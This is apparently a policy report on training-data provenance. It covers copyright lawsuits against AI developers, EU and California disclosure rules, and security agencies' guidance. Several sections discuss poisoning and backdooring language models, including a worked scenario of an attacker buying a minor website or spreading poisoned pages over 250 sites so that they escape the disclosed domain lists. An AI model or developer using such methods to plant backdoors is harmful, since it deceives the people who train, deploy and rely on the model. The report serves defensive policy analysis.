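Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use. He considered it highly transformative, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their work. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that no longer existed. Keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use. Buying a book later would not cancel Anthropic's liability for pirating it, though it might affect the damages.

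The best argument for treating provenance as a copyright matter is that the text of a copy can't show whether the copy is lawful. Telling which copy of *The Lost Night* was lawful took a record of how and when each one was acquired. A copy's origin can make it unlawful under copyright law, whereas in security the origin is only a clue to what the text might contain. An unaltered pirated novel is no more likely to plant a backdoor than a scan of one bought from a bookshop.

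Anthropic settled before a trial over the pirated library. In July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín rejected objections that the $1.5 billion settlement was too small and gave it final approval. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes it as the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Damages for that many books would have been about $360 million at the legal minimum of $750 each and about $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement.

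Records helped make the case manageable. Along with two of the pirate collections, Anthropic had downloaded catalogues that listed titles, authors and ISBNs. Without these catalogues, matching millions of files to their copyright owners would have been much harder.

The ruling still gives rights-holders less than they want. A developer that buys second-hand books can train on them without asking the authors, who receive nothing from the sale. Alsup accepted that a market in training licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to control it. If higher courts agree, provenance records will help police how developers acquire copies but will do much less to secure consent or payment. The Copyright Alliance, a US group that represents rights-holders, welcomed his decision on piracy but argues in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy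 Message* that he gave too little attention to the effect on the market for the books.

### Protected text that came through a supplier

ROSS Intelligence, a start-up building a legal search tool, got into trouble over material it had paid for. It first asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to use Westlaw, a legal database, but Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. Tobitt (2025) recounts in *Thomson Reuters wins ‘fair use’ AI copyright ruling* that ROSS then bought about 25,000 "bulk memos", compilations of legal questions.

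Lawyers hired by the supplier, LegalEase, had written the questions using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court decision. LegalEase had told them to use the headnotes but not to just paste them in, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025).

In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, as LawNext (2025) reported. He had largely refused to rule for Thomson Reuters in 2023 but changed his mind after studying the material more closely. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough to protect, and ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose because it wanted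 to compete directly with Westlaw.

A provenance record that listed LegalEase as the source would have been accurate, but it would not have revealed the problem unless it also showed what LegalEase's lawyers were working from. A developer that buys poisoned examples from a contractor has the same difficulty. Rights-holders and security investigators would both benefit from records that trace data through suppliers to the original material.

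Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling matters for companies like OpenAI. ROSS's tool found existing court decisions and did not write new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this difference from generative AI, but that copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to come up in other AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, makes the rights-holders' case that the ruling will matter.

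Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work to reach a wide audience, takes the opposite side in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). It thinks the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording if there are very few ways to express the idea. Licence records become less useful for enforcing copyright as the law permits more copying without a licence.

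### Fights over training records

Training records have become a subject of litigation. In *Bartz*, the authors suing Anthropic asked which books it had copied from its library and why. Anthropic answered that the request was too broad and that it couldn't count all its copies. It had handed over a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind various models, but took it back in April 2025.

This hurt Anthropic, because a company that relies on fair use has to prove it. Alsup held every gap in the evidence against the company. He declined to rule that fair use covered any further copies Anthropic's engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training. Good records can therefore protect a developer in court, which partly offsets the fear that opponents will use them against it.

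Authors and news publishers have had similar disputes with OpenAI in their pending suits against it and Microsoft. OpenAI let lawyers for The New York Times and other newspapers search its training data on dedicated computers. In November 2024, the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the search results stored on one machine. The lawyers and their experts had by then spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original file names and folders. The lawyers said the recovered data therefore couldn't be used to show where OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles. OpenAI denied deleting evidence and blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested.

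Another dispute concerns two datasets of pirated books that OpenAI deleted in 2022. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to give the authors' lawyers internal messages about the deletion. Deleting such data would also prevent a security team from searching it for poisoned examples.

### Does security need licence records?

Supporters of the copyright view can argue that security doesn't need copyright information. Attackers ignore licences, or choose a permissive one so that more developers will use their poisoned dataset. Someone who writes a malicious web page owns the copyright in it and is unlikely to sue. A contractor can sell poisoned examples under a valid contract. Some dangerous material, such as old US army manuals on making explosives, has no copyright owner because US copyright doesn't protect works that federal employees write as part of their job.

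All of this is true, and it shows that you can learn almost nothing from a licence about whether data is safe. But security may still need provenance, because an investigator can use the rest of the provenance record regardless of who owns the text.

The same facts also weaken the case for treating copyright compliance as evidence of safety. A developer could license every document, obey every opt-out and still train a model with a backdoor. A regulator that checked only the developer's licences would have no reason to suspect the backdoor.

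Acquiring data lawfully may slightly reduce the risk of poisoning. Nobody can edit a printed book after it leaves the warehouse, whereas many unknown people may have handled the files in a pirate library. A contract also gives the developer a named company to question if something goes wrong.

Copyright law can also encourage better internal security. Alsup contrasted Anthropic's library, from which hundreds of engineers could make copies, with the tightly controlled collections in earlier cases about Google's book-scanning project. Restricting access would also make it harder for an insider to tamper with the data.

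These benefits are accidental, and an attacker could get around some of them. The 420,000 poisoned tokens that made a large model write gibberish would fill only about four novels, which an attacker could self-publish. A developer trying to buy every book in the world would be unlikely to vet each author. The attack might not work in that form, since Souly and colleagues spread the tokens over 250 documents.

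Some of the researchers who did most to expose bad licensing do not see provenance as mainly about rights. Longpre and colleagues argue that the same records would help developers find private information, bias and unwanted synthetic text. They want one standard that covers all these problems instead of a separate tool for each. Content credentials can show where a picture came from but do not cover its copyright status or privacy risks, and opt-out registries deal only with consent. The researchers concede that a single standard would not directly address most AI harms. They also accept that a burdensome version could favour large companies and that an incomplete one could create a false sense of security.

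Their broader case is mostly about accidents and carelessness, not attackers. Mahari and colleagues similarly warn that poor documentation can let test questions leak into training data or cause unintended behaviour. A single standard could include the hashes and custody records that a security investigator needs, but developers would probably fill in the copyright fields more carefully. Rights-holders have a financial reason to look for mistakes in those fields and can sue over them, while no outside group has a comparable incentive to check the hashes.

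## What must developers disclose by law, and would it reveal a compromised source?

Disclosure laws probably wouldn't reveal a compromised source if it was a small website. The EU's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data and keep fuller documentation for regulators, but neither has to list individual pages. The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce rights such as copyright. The Act also has a rule against data poisoning, but it covers a different group of systems and won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

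### Why the EU requires a public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. According to recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, the summary should help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights".

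The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) expands on this and lists copyright first among the summary's purposes. The summary should also help people enforce data protection and consumer rights, let companies that build on a model check the data for diversity, support academic research and make markets more competitive. Security is not on the list. The closest item is research, because the notice mentions academics who want to study the risks and harms associated with the data.

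So the public training summary is chiefly a copyright measure, though a broad one. It has to cover every stage of training and all types of data, including pages of malicious code, whether or not anyone owns the rights.

### What the template asks for

Developers must use the Commission's template, which has three parts. The first identifies the model and gives the amount of text, images, audio and video in very wide bands. The top band for text is anything over ten trillion tokens. The second covers the sources of the data, and the third covers how the developer respected opt-outs and removed illegal content, including child abuse images like those in LAION-5B.

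The level of detail in the second part depends on the source.

| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link if there is one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights-holders | Whether it has any such licences, and the type of media |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already public, otherwise a general description |
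| Pages from its own crawler | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site and a list of top domains |
| User data | The products it came from and the type of media |
| Synthetic data | The names of any models on the market that wrote it, and a description of any others |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. Developers don't have to reveal how they mixed their sources.

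The Commission set these limits to protect trade secrets. It requires the least detail about licensed data because the rights-holders signed the contracts and already know about them. That makes sense for copyright but leaves a security gap, because private datasets are a likely route for poisoned data, and a developer can leave a supplier's name out of the summary if the arrangement isn't public.

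The developer must list the top 10% of the domain names it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether developers should rank domains separately for each type of media, and that this vagueness could encourage them to disclose less.

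Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, a proposal for the template, described a list like this as documenting the "head of the distribution", meaning the biggest sources. A large newspaper can use it to find out whether a developer copied its site. But an attacker is more likely to have bought a little-known site, which the list would probably omit.

The notice also recommends, but doesn't require, that developers answer requests about domains that aren't on the list. Its wording refers to protected works that rights-holders have put online, so a publisher asking about its own site clearly qualifies, but a security researcher asking about someone else's site might not.

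The entry on synthetic data may be the most useful for security. If a widely used model were found to have a hidden trait, the summaries would show which later models had been trained on its output, provided their developers had filled in the entry properly. The Commission included this entry partly to show when one company's model has been used to train another's, so any help in tracing subliminal learning is a side effect.

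Pages that a chatbot finds by searching while it answers are outside the mandatory sections, unless the model learns from them.

### The confidential file

Under Article 53(1)(a), the provider must also keep technical documentation, which the public never sees. The provider must give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, or to a national authority on request.

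Annex XI, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires this document to include the "type and provenance of data", the number of data points, and how the developer obtained, selected and filtered them. It must also describe measures to detect unsuitable data sources, a phrase broad enough to include a hijacked website.

The Act doesn't define provenance, however, and the standard way of meeting the requirement covers it only narrowly. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter includes a form for the technical documentation, where developers record provenance by ticking boxes for broad kinds of source, such as web crawling, user data and public datasets. Elsewhere on the form they describe how they chose and cleaned the data, but they could complete all of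 it honestly without naming any websites.

Developers of free and open-source models must publish a summary but are exempt from the technical documentation, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, which in practice means the largest models.

The poisoned checkpoints that Microsoft's researchers warned about could fall outside both duties. Under Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and fine-tuning a backdoor into a small coding model takes far less.

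### The rule on poisoning

Article 15 of the AI Act directly addresses poisoning, but only for high-risk systems. These include software that screens job applicants or decides on loans, and the AI in some medical devices. According to the European Commission's online copy of the provision, *Article 15*, protections for these systems must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data or any pre-trained components.

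Article 10 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their data properly, which covers how they collected it and where it came from. Most of the article is about accuracy, representativeness and bias. The European Commission's *Annex 4* also requires the documentation for these systems to describe the provenance of their training datasets.

The law requires both records of origin and protection against poisoning, but it doesn't present the records as a means of protection. A provider could meet Article 15 with filters and model scans alone if those were adequate for the risk, which is fairly close to what sceptics of the safety view recommend. A defender of the safety view could answer that the duty to "respond to" an attack is hard to meet without records, since the provider would need to find out what else the attacker had supplied.

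None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. General coding agents aren't on the high-risk list, so the rules normally won't cover the kind of agent in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

One company can also have the duty to guard against poisoning while another has the information about the training data. Suppose a company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's general-purpose model. From December 2027, the company will need suitable measures against a poisoned base model. Annex XII (also on artificialintelligenceact.eu) entitles it to learn the type and provenance of the model's training data and how the developer curated it. If the developer answers "web crawling, filtered for quality", the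 company can't use that to check the data for poisoning. It would have to test the model itself or rely on the developer's word.

### Does the Code of Practice cover data integrity?

The Code's safety and security chapter applies to developers of models with systemic risk. It lists reviewing training data, for instance for signs of poisoning or tampering, as one way to gather information about a risk, and filtering training data as an example of a safety measure. Developers may choose other methods in both cases.

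The detailed security commitments mostly aim to prevent the theft of unreleased model weights. They include access controls and staff background checks, which would also help against data tampering. But the chapter does not require developers to hash every document or keep a custody log.

The Code is optional, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the template for the public summary is compulsory. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must meet the Act's duties another way. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has made no commitments under the transparency and copyright chapters.

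### Who has published a summary

The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025 for new models, though the AI Office couldn't enforce it for another year. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google launched Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both companies had published only very short descriptions of the training data, much as they had for earlier models.

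In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for public summaries of training content up to January 2026. They found four, all from smaller developers or open projects, along with a Microsoft file for its Phi-4 model that followed a similar structure. They gave each document separate scores for transparency and usefulness, based on up to 242 questions weighted by importance.

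The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Bria AI, Hugging Face and the Polish project SpeakLeash scored between 82% and 88% for transparency, although SpeakLeash got only 71.1% for usefulness. Microsoft's file for Phi-4 scored 33.3% for transparency and 24.5% for usefulness, and got zero for its information on crawled data. Phi-4 came out before August 2025, so Microsoft wasn't yet required to have a summary for it.

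A developer can score highly by filling in the template well while revealing little about its data. Bria got 94.7% for usefulness partly because it said it had trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little detail. Blankvoort and colleagues scored the summaries without access to the underlying data, so a false summary could have scored well if it was complete and clearly written.

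As of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published nothing that met the requirement, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, more than seven months after the model came out and three days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

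By 7 August there were 39 summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab, where two of the January study's three authors work, now keeps a running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but don't have it. In it, the lab gives most of the largest developers mediocre grades.

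| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta's Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Enforcement seems to have had an effect. In early August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent have since appeared on the list. The count of missing summaries is less certain. It includes GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, but OpenAI may not have to publish a separate summary for Sol if it derives from GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one.

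On 7 August, the lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, which is the most important finding for tracing a bad source. OpenAI's later summary for GPT-6 Astra also gave only categories, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". The template asks for names and uses "example.com" to show the format.

The same summary shows that OpenAI can filter by source. It used a US government list of notorious piracy markets to help decide which sites to leave out. A list of recently sold or hijacked domains could be used the same way, but the summary doesn't mention one, and no field in the template would require it to.

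### What the AI Office has asked for

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of models and require corrections (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026). The fine for a missing or inadequate summary can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

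The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* outlines the security questions the EU sent to some developers of the most advanced models. It draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. The questions covered how the companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders and how they monitor models after release. Poisoned training data wasn't among the topics she described.

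The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including developers that had failed to publish a training summary. It sent different questions, about security, to a smaller group of companies. In practice, then, it is treating the summary as part of copyright enforcement and handling security separately.

The Commission's notice also limits the AI Office to supervising whether a summary meets the requirement, without "a work-by-work assessment" of whether it matches the training data. The office can detect a missing list of domains much more easily than a single domain left off the list.

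Martino Lena argues that access to documents won't be enough, because developers still decide for themselves what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. She wants a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Decisions about which sources are unsuitable for training seem to belong in it.

The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. The office could learn of a poisoned dataset through either one sooner than through a training summary.

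### California's AB 2013

California's disclosure law, AB 2013, has a different purpose. Jacqui Irwin, the state legislator who wrote it, presented it as a way for consumers to compare AI products and decide how much to trust them. Since 1 January 2026, the law has applied to generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially changed since 2022 and made available to Californians.

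Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. In it, they must disclose the sources or owners of the datasets, when they collected and first used the data, and any cleaning or other processing they did. They must also disclose whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether they used synthetic data.

The dates and processing steps are closer to what a security investigator needs than the EU's fields are, but they apply to whole datasets, and a dataset could be an entire web crawl covering several years. Security comes up in the law mainly as a reason for exemption. Developers don't have to disclose anything about systems whose only purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, or about systems developed for national security and made available only to federal bodies.

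xAI sued to stop the law in December 2025. It argued that the choice of datasets is a trade secret, so forced disclosure would amount to taking its property without compensation. It also argued that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to suspend the law while the case went on. This left the duty to disclose in place without finally deciding whether the law is constitutional.

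Although the case isn't about poisoning, it matters for the safety view because a law requiring developers to publish page-level records would face a much harder constitutional challenge than one requiring only a high-level summary. Confidential records would avoid most of the trade-secret argument, since competitors would never see them.

### Would 250 pages on a minor website show up?

Suppose an attacker buys a minor website and fills it with 250 poisoned pages, each as long as the documents Souly and colleagues used, for a total of 420,000 tokens. A developer's crawler collects the pages, they pass the filters, and the finished model has a backdoor that nobody has noticed.

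The EU's public training summary is the disclosure most likely to name the site. If the crawler collected ten trillion tokens from 20 million domains, the average would be 500,000 tokens per domain. A few enormous sites would hold much of that text, so a site with 420,000 tokens might fall just inside or just outside the top tenth of domains, which the summary lists. If the site made the list, it would be one of two million names. The list wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the site, which pages the developer took, or whether it took them before or after the sale.

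Disclosing the site's name would still be of some use once somebody suspected the site, because outsiders could then see which developers had crawled it. But an attacker could avoid disclosure by spreading the pages over 250 websites. If each site held only 1,680 tokens of poisoned text and nothing else, they would all fall far below the top 10%.

The list wouldn't apply if the developer got the pages from Common Crawl, since the template treats that as a public dataset. But Common Crawl publishes a searchable index for each of its crawls, so if the developer stated which crawls it used, anyone could look up the site and find the address and collection time of every page. They wouldn't know which pages the developer's filters had kept. The AI Accountability Lab found that most providers using Common Crawl don't say which version they used, and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't either.

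| Document | Who can read it | What it would show about the 250 pages |
|---|---|---|
| EU public training summary | Anyone | Possibly the site's name, with no pages or dates |
| EU technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities | That the developer crawled the web, and how it filtered what it found |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Much the same, in less detail |
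| EU documentation for high-risk systems | Authorities, once the duties apply | The general origin of the datasets |
| California's AB 2013 summary | Anyone | The broad source, the collection period and the type of processing |

None of these documents would warn anyone about the pages, though a perfect provenance record wouldn't either.

The laws also do little to ensure that a compromised source can be traced. If a security firm later exposed the site, the AI Office could ask the developer for information beyond its documentation that the Office needed to check compliance with the AI Act. If the developer had kept logs, it could search them and report how many of the 250 pages it had used. But neither the AI Act nor AB 2013 expressly requires a developer of general-purpose models to log every page, so the developer might truthfully answer that it doesn't know.

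## What do security agencies recommend, and is any of it binding?

Security agencies already treat provenance as a security control. They advise organisations to log where their data came from, sign every change to it and get assurances about any data and models they obtain from outside. Very little of this is binding. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have agreed a detailed but voluntary list of what to record. A US defence law orders the Pentagon to set security rules for the AI it buys. The rules must address data poisoning, but they won't necessarily require provenance records.

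### The NSA's guidance

The NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners wrote their 2025 guidance mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The first of its ten general practices is to use reliable sources and track provenance. None of the ten deals with licences or copyright, so the agencies evidently see a security reason to keep provenance records, whoever owns the data.

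The agencies recommend that an organisation sign a dataset when it arrives. Anyone who later changes an item should sign the change, and the database should keep both versions, so a cropped photograph becomes a second entry. Before each training run, the organisation should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abandon the run and audit the whole database. The agencies also want signatures on post-training data, using methods that should withstand attack by quantum computers.

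These steps protect data after it arrives. For data and models prepared by others, the agencies rely partly on promises. The agencies say dataset publishers should certify, to the best of their ability, that their data contains nothing malicious or inaccurate. Developers of foundation models, the general models that other companies build on, should give assurances about their sources and certify that their training data contained nothing known to be compromised. The agencies advise caution about any model without these assurances.

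The word "known" excludes most of the threats that motivate the safety view. A backdoor is most useful to an attacker while nobody else knows about it, and during that time a supplier could truthfully certify the poisoned data. In the earlier example of the tutorial website that changed hands, the developer could have honestly signed a certificate in both January and June.

A supplier that never checks its data will never know of a problem, even one that others could identify. A database of known abuse images existed long before anyone reported finding such images in LAION-5B. This kind of certificate therefore rewards carelessness unless the buyer also asks what the supplier checked. The NSA and its partners partly address this. They say developers would ideally describe their filtering and provide evidence, such as test results, that it works. But they also admit that nobody can yet prescribe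 precise methods for filtering web-scale data, which they call "a best-effort endeavor".

Later research has weakened some of the agencies' other advice. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. That didn't work in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, though it could still help against attacks like Phantom Transfer, which depend on the percentage of poisoned examples. The agencies also say that a sudden, large change in a model's performance is more likely to mean an attack, while a gradual one probably means that real-world data has diverged from the training data. Watching for sudden changes might catch sabotage, but not a well-made backdoor.

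The agencies advise organisations that can't afford to check web-crawled data for malicious material not to use it until some sort of "trust infrastructure" exists. Taken literally, this would stop many small developers from pretraining language models.

### The G7's list of ingredients

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published the minimum elements it thinks such a list should have. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries agreed on them, in collaboration with the European Commission.

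The 50 elements are grouped into seven clusters. The metadata cluster describes the list itself, including who wrote it and when, and has a place for the author's digital signature. Another cluster covers the AI system as a whole and how data flows through it. The other five cover models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance.

The dataset cluster has ten elements. The last column of the table shows which side of the provenance dispute would find each one more useful.

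| Element | What goes in it | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The dataset's public name | Both |
| Description | The stage of training or testing it was for, and whether it is public | Both |
| Content | The subject matter and file format | Both |
| Identifier | A web address or similar reference | Both |
| Hash | One hash of the dataset file | Security |
| Provenance | Sources, creator, collection methods, processing, labelling and how any synthetic data was made | Both |
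| Statistical properties | Averages, ranges and similar figures | Security, slightly |
| Sensitivity | Whether it has personal, copyrighted, sensitive or national security data | Copyright and privacy |
| Dependency relationship | The software used to make it, and any dataset it derives from | Both |
| Licence | A link to the licence | Copyright |

So one document can serve both purposes. The agencies wrote it to improve cybersecurity, but a publisher's lawyer could use most of the dataset elements, and two of those elements would do little to help anyone investigating a backdoor.

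It would be less useful for tracing a bad web page. The list has elements for a model's version and date but not for a dataset's, and the examples under provenance don't include collection dates. A single hash would show that something in a dataset had changed but not which document. A developer could fill in all ten elements for its own web crawl without naming a website. The EU's public summary does cover crawl dates and top domains.

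The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that the elements are "not mandatory" and don't create requirements, standards or legislation. It also warns that a list can't provide much protection unless organisations connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. For ordinary software, those tools draw on large public databases of known flaws. No comparable database exists for poisoned datasets, so even a company with a complete list would have little to check it against.

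### CISA's update for ordinary software

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) came out two months after the G7 list and replaces a US list from 2021. CISA wrote it with 17 partner agencies from around the world. It adds ten fields, including a hash for each component, the method used to calculate the hash, and the component's licence.

CISA says the licence field helps organisations manage the risk of copyright infringement claims. It adds that a company with wrong or fraudulent licence information may be unable to rely on the software or get support from its maker. Security agencies evidently accept copyright information in a security document, even when AI isn't involved.

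The update also asks authors to distinguish between information they don't have and information they are withholding. That distinction would be valuable for training data. If a website turned out to be malicious, a developer that had withheld its sources could still search its records for the site, while one that never knew its sources could not.

CISA's update adds no elements specifically for AI and refers readers to the G7 list instead. Authors may leave out files that aren't code, so they can omit a training dataset. The update creates no new legal requirements.

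### How much is already covered?

AI developers may not need many new security practices. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, Sherman (2025) argues that AI data faces many of the same risks as any other data. Encryption, access controls and monitoring already protect hospital records and company secrets, and they can protect stored training sets and model weights in much the same way. Organisations that treat AI as a special case may overlook standards they should have adopted years ago.

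He points out that existing controls don't stop someone from poisoning data before a developer collects it, and don't detect a backdoor in a trained model. He recommends better filtering to counter poisoning, and testing how a model behaves to find backdoors. He also recommends inspecting the model's architecture, the layout through which data flows, because an attacker can put a backdoor there without touching the training data.

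This is close to the sceptics' case, since neither remedy is a record of origin. But Sherman also wants organisations to "know your supplier", as banks must know their customers, and that involves asking about provenance. If a university's website offers a dataset, for example, a company should ask whether the university made it or merely hosts it, and whether strangers can upload files. He acknowledges that the answers may be hard to get, because companies are secretive and many public datasets have an unclear history.

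### Where the comparison with software fails

Lists of components work well for software because people can inspect a component and replace it. In March 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in two releases of XZ Utils, a compression tool that most versions of Linux use. An organisation with a complete software list could search for those release numbers and, if it found one, install an older release. If it found neither, it could conclude that it wasn't affected. CISA wants lists to be complete enough that an organisation can rule out a newly reported flaw when the affected component isn't listed.

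A list of datasets can rarely show that a model wasn't trained on poisoned data. If the poisoned page was in Common Crawl, every developer that lists Common Crawl might have trained on it. Clearing a particular model would require a record of the individual pages used to train it, and a bill of materials isn't that detailed.

A document's effect on a model is also harder to inspect than a suspicious piece of code, which an engineer can read or run on its own. Each training step slightly changes a huge number of parameters, and later steps change the same ones again, so the document's effect is spread through the weights and mixed with the effects of all the other training data. Attribution methods can estimate that effect, but no one can isolate it in the weights and examine it directly.

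Replacing or deleting the document in the dataset does not change a model already trained on it, and retraining without it can mean starting almost from scratch.

Software isn't always easy to inspect either. The XZ attacker hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data, and the engineer found it only because logins had become slightly slow. Sherman points out that software buyers often can't see inside the products and manage the risk with audits and monitoring.

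The comparison also works much better for whole models than for documents. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can treat the model as a component, with a maker, a version and a hash, and can switch to another if it proves to be compromised. The G7 list covers these details, as well as any earlier models the developer fine-tuned or distilled to make the current one, so customers could find products built on a bad base model. Knowing a model's lineage would also help with subliminal learning. An AI bill of materials will therefore probably be better at tracing compromised models than compromised documents.

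### Who keeps these records?

There seem to be no published figures on how many developers keep an AI bill of materials. The best account of adoption is *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Friedman led much of the US government's work on software bills of materials, and he and Leiserson describe the practice for AI as "nascent".

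The two main formats for software lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now describe models and datasets. Several companies sell tools that produce AI lists, and at least two open-source projects do the same. Friedman and Leiserson also know of major contractors that claim to be using the lists internally, possibly because they expect the government to require them. Lists for software are much further along. One tracker that Friedman and Leiserson cite counted 88 standards and regulations related to software bills of materials in June 2026.

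They doubt that the G7 list can serve as a minimum standard, because it is voluntary and some of its elements, such as "security controls", are too vague to fill in consistently. They also say that the G7 group didn't base the list on input from the wider community that would have to use it.

Their own proposal separates the dataset information that organisations could record consistently today from the information that needs more work. The first group covers a dataset's name, version or date, location, hash or equivalent, sensitivity, licence, supplier and creator. The second covers its underlying sources, any earlier datasets it came from, its country of origin and its processing history.

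This division favours the copyright view. The licence field is ready and can borrow from the well-established system for open-source software. Most of what an investigator would need to trace a poisoned page isn't ready. Friedman and Leiserson say that even the hash can be difficult for a very large or constantly changing collection.

Another obstacle is that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so the sources will often be missing for the models most people use. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have authors mark them as unknown, hoping that visible gaps will lead customers to ask for more.

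### What the law requires

In the United States, the closest thing to a binding rule is in defence procurement. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence law enacted in December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the department's AI. The framework must address supply chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", as quoted by the law firm Freshfields.

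Once the framework exists, the Pentagon has to add it to its purchasing regulations and its cybersecurity certification programme for contractors, according to *CMMC for AI?* by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Companies that develop or host AI for the department would then have to comply.

The Pentagon could write its security requirements with or without a duty to keep provenance records. Congress told it to weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits, and it could decide that scanning finished models is cheaper than tracking data. It could also follow guidance from the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, and ask for signed records or certificates.

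Section 1512 of the same law requires a department-wide security policy for the AI systems the department uses, and the policy must address data poisoning, among other risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Congress also asked for a review of current practices and gaps by 31 August 2026, as Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reported. Both sections give instructions to the Pentagon, so neither by itself obliges a contractor to record where its training data came from.

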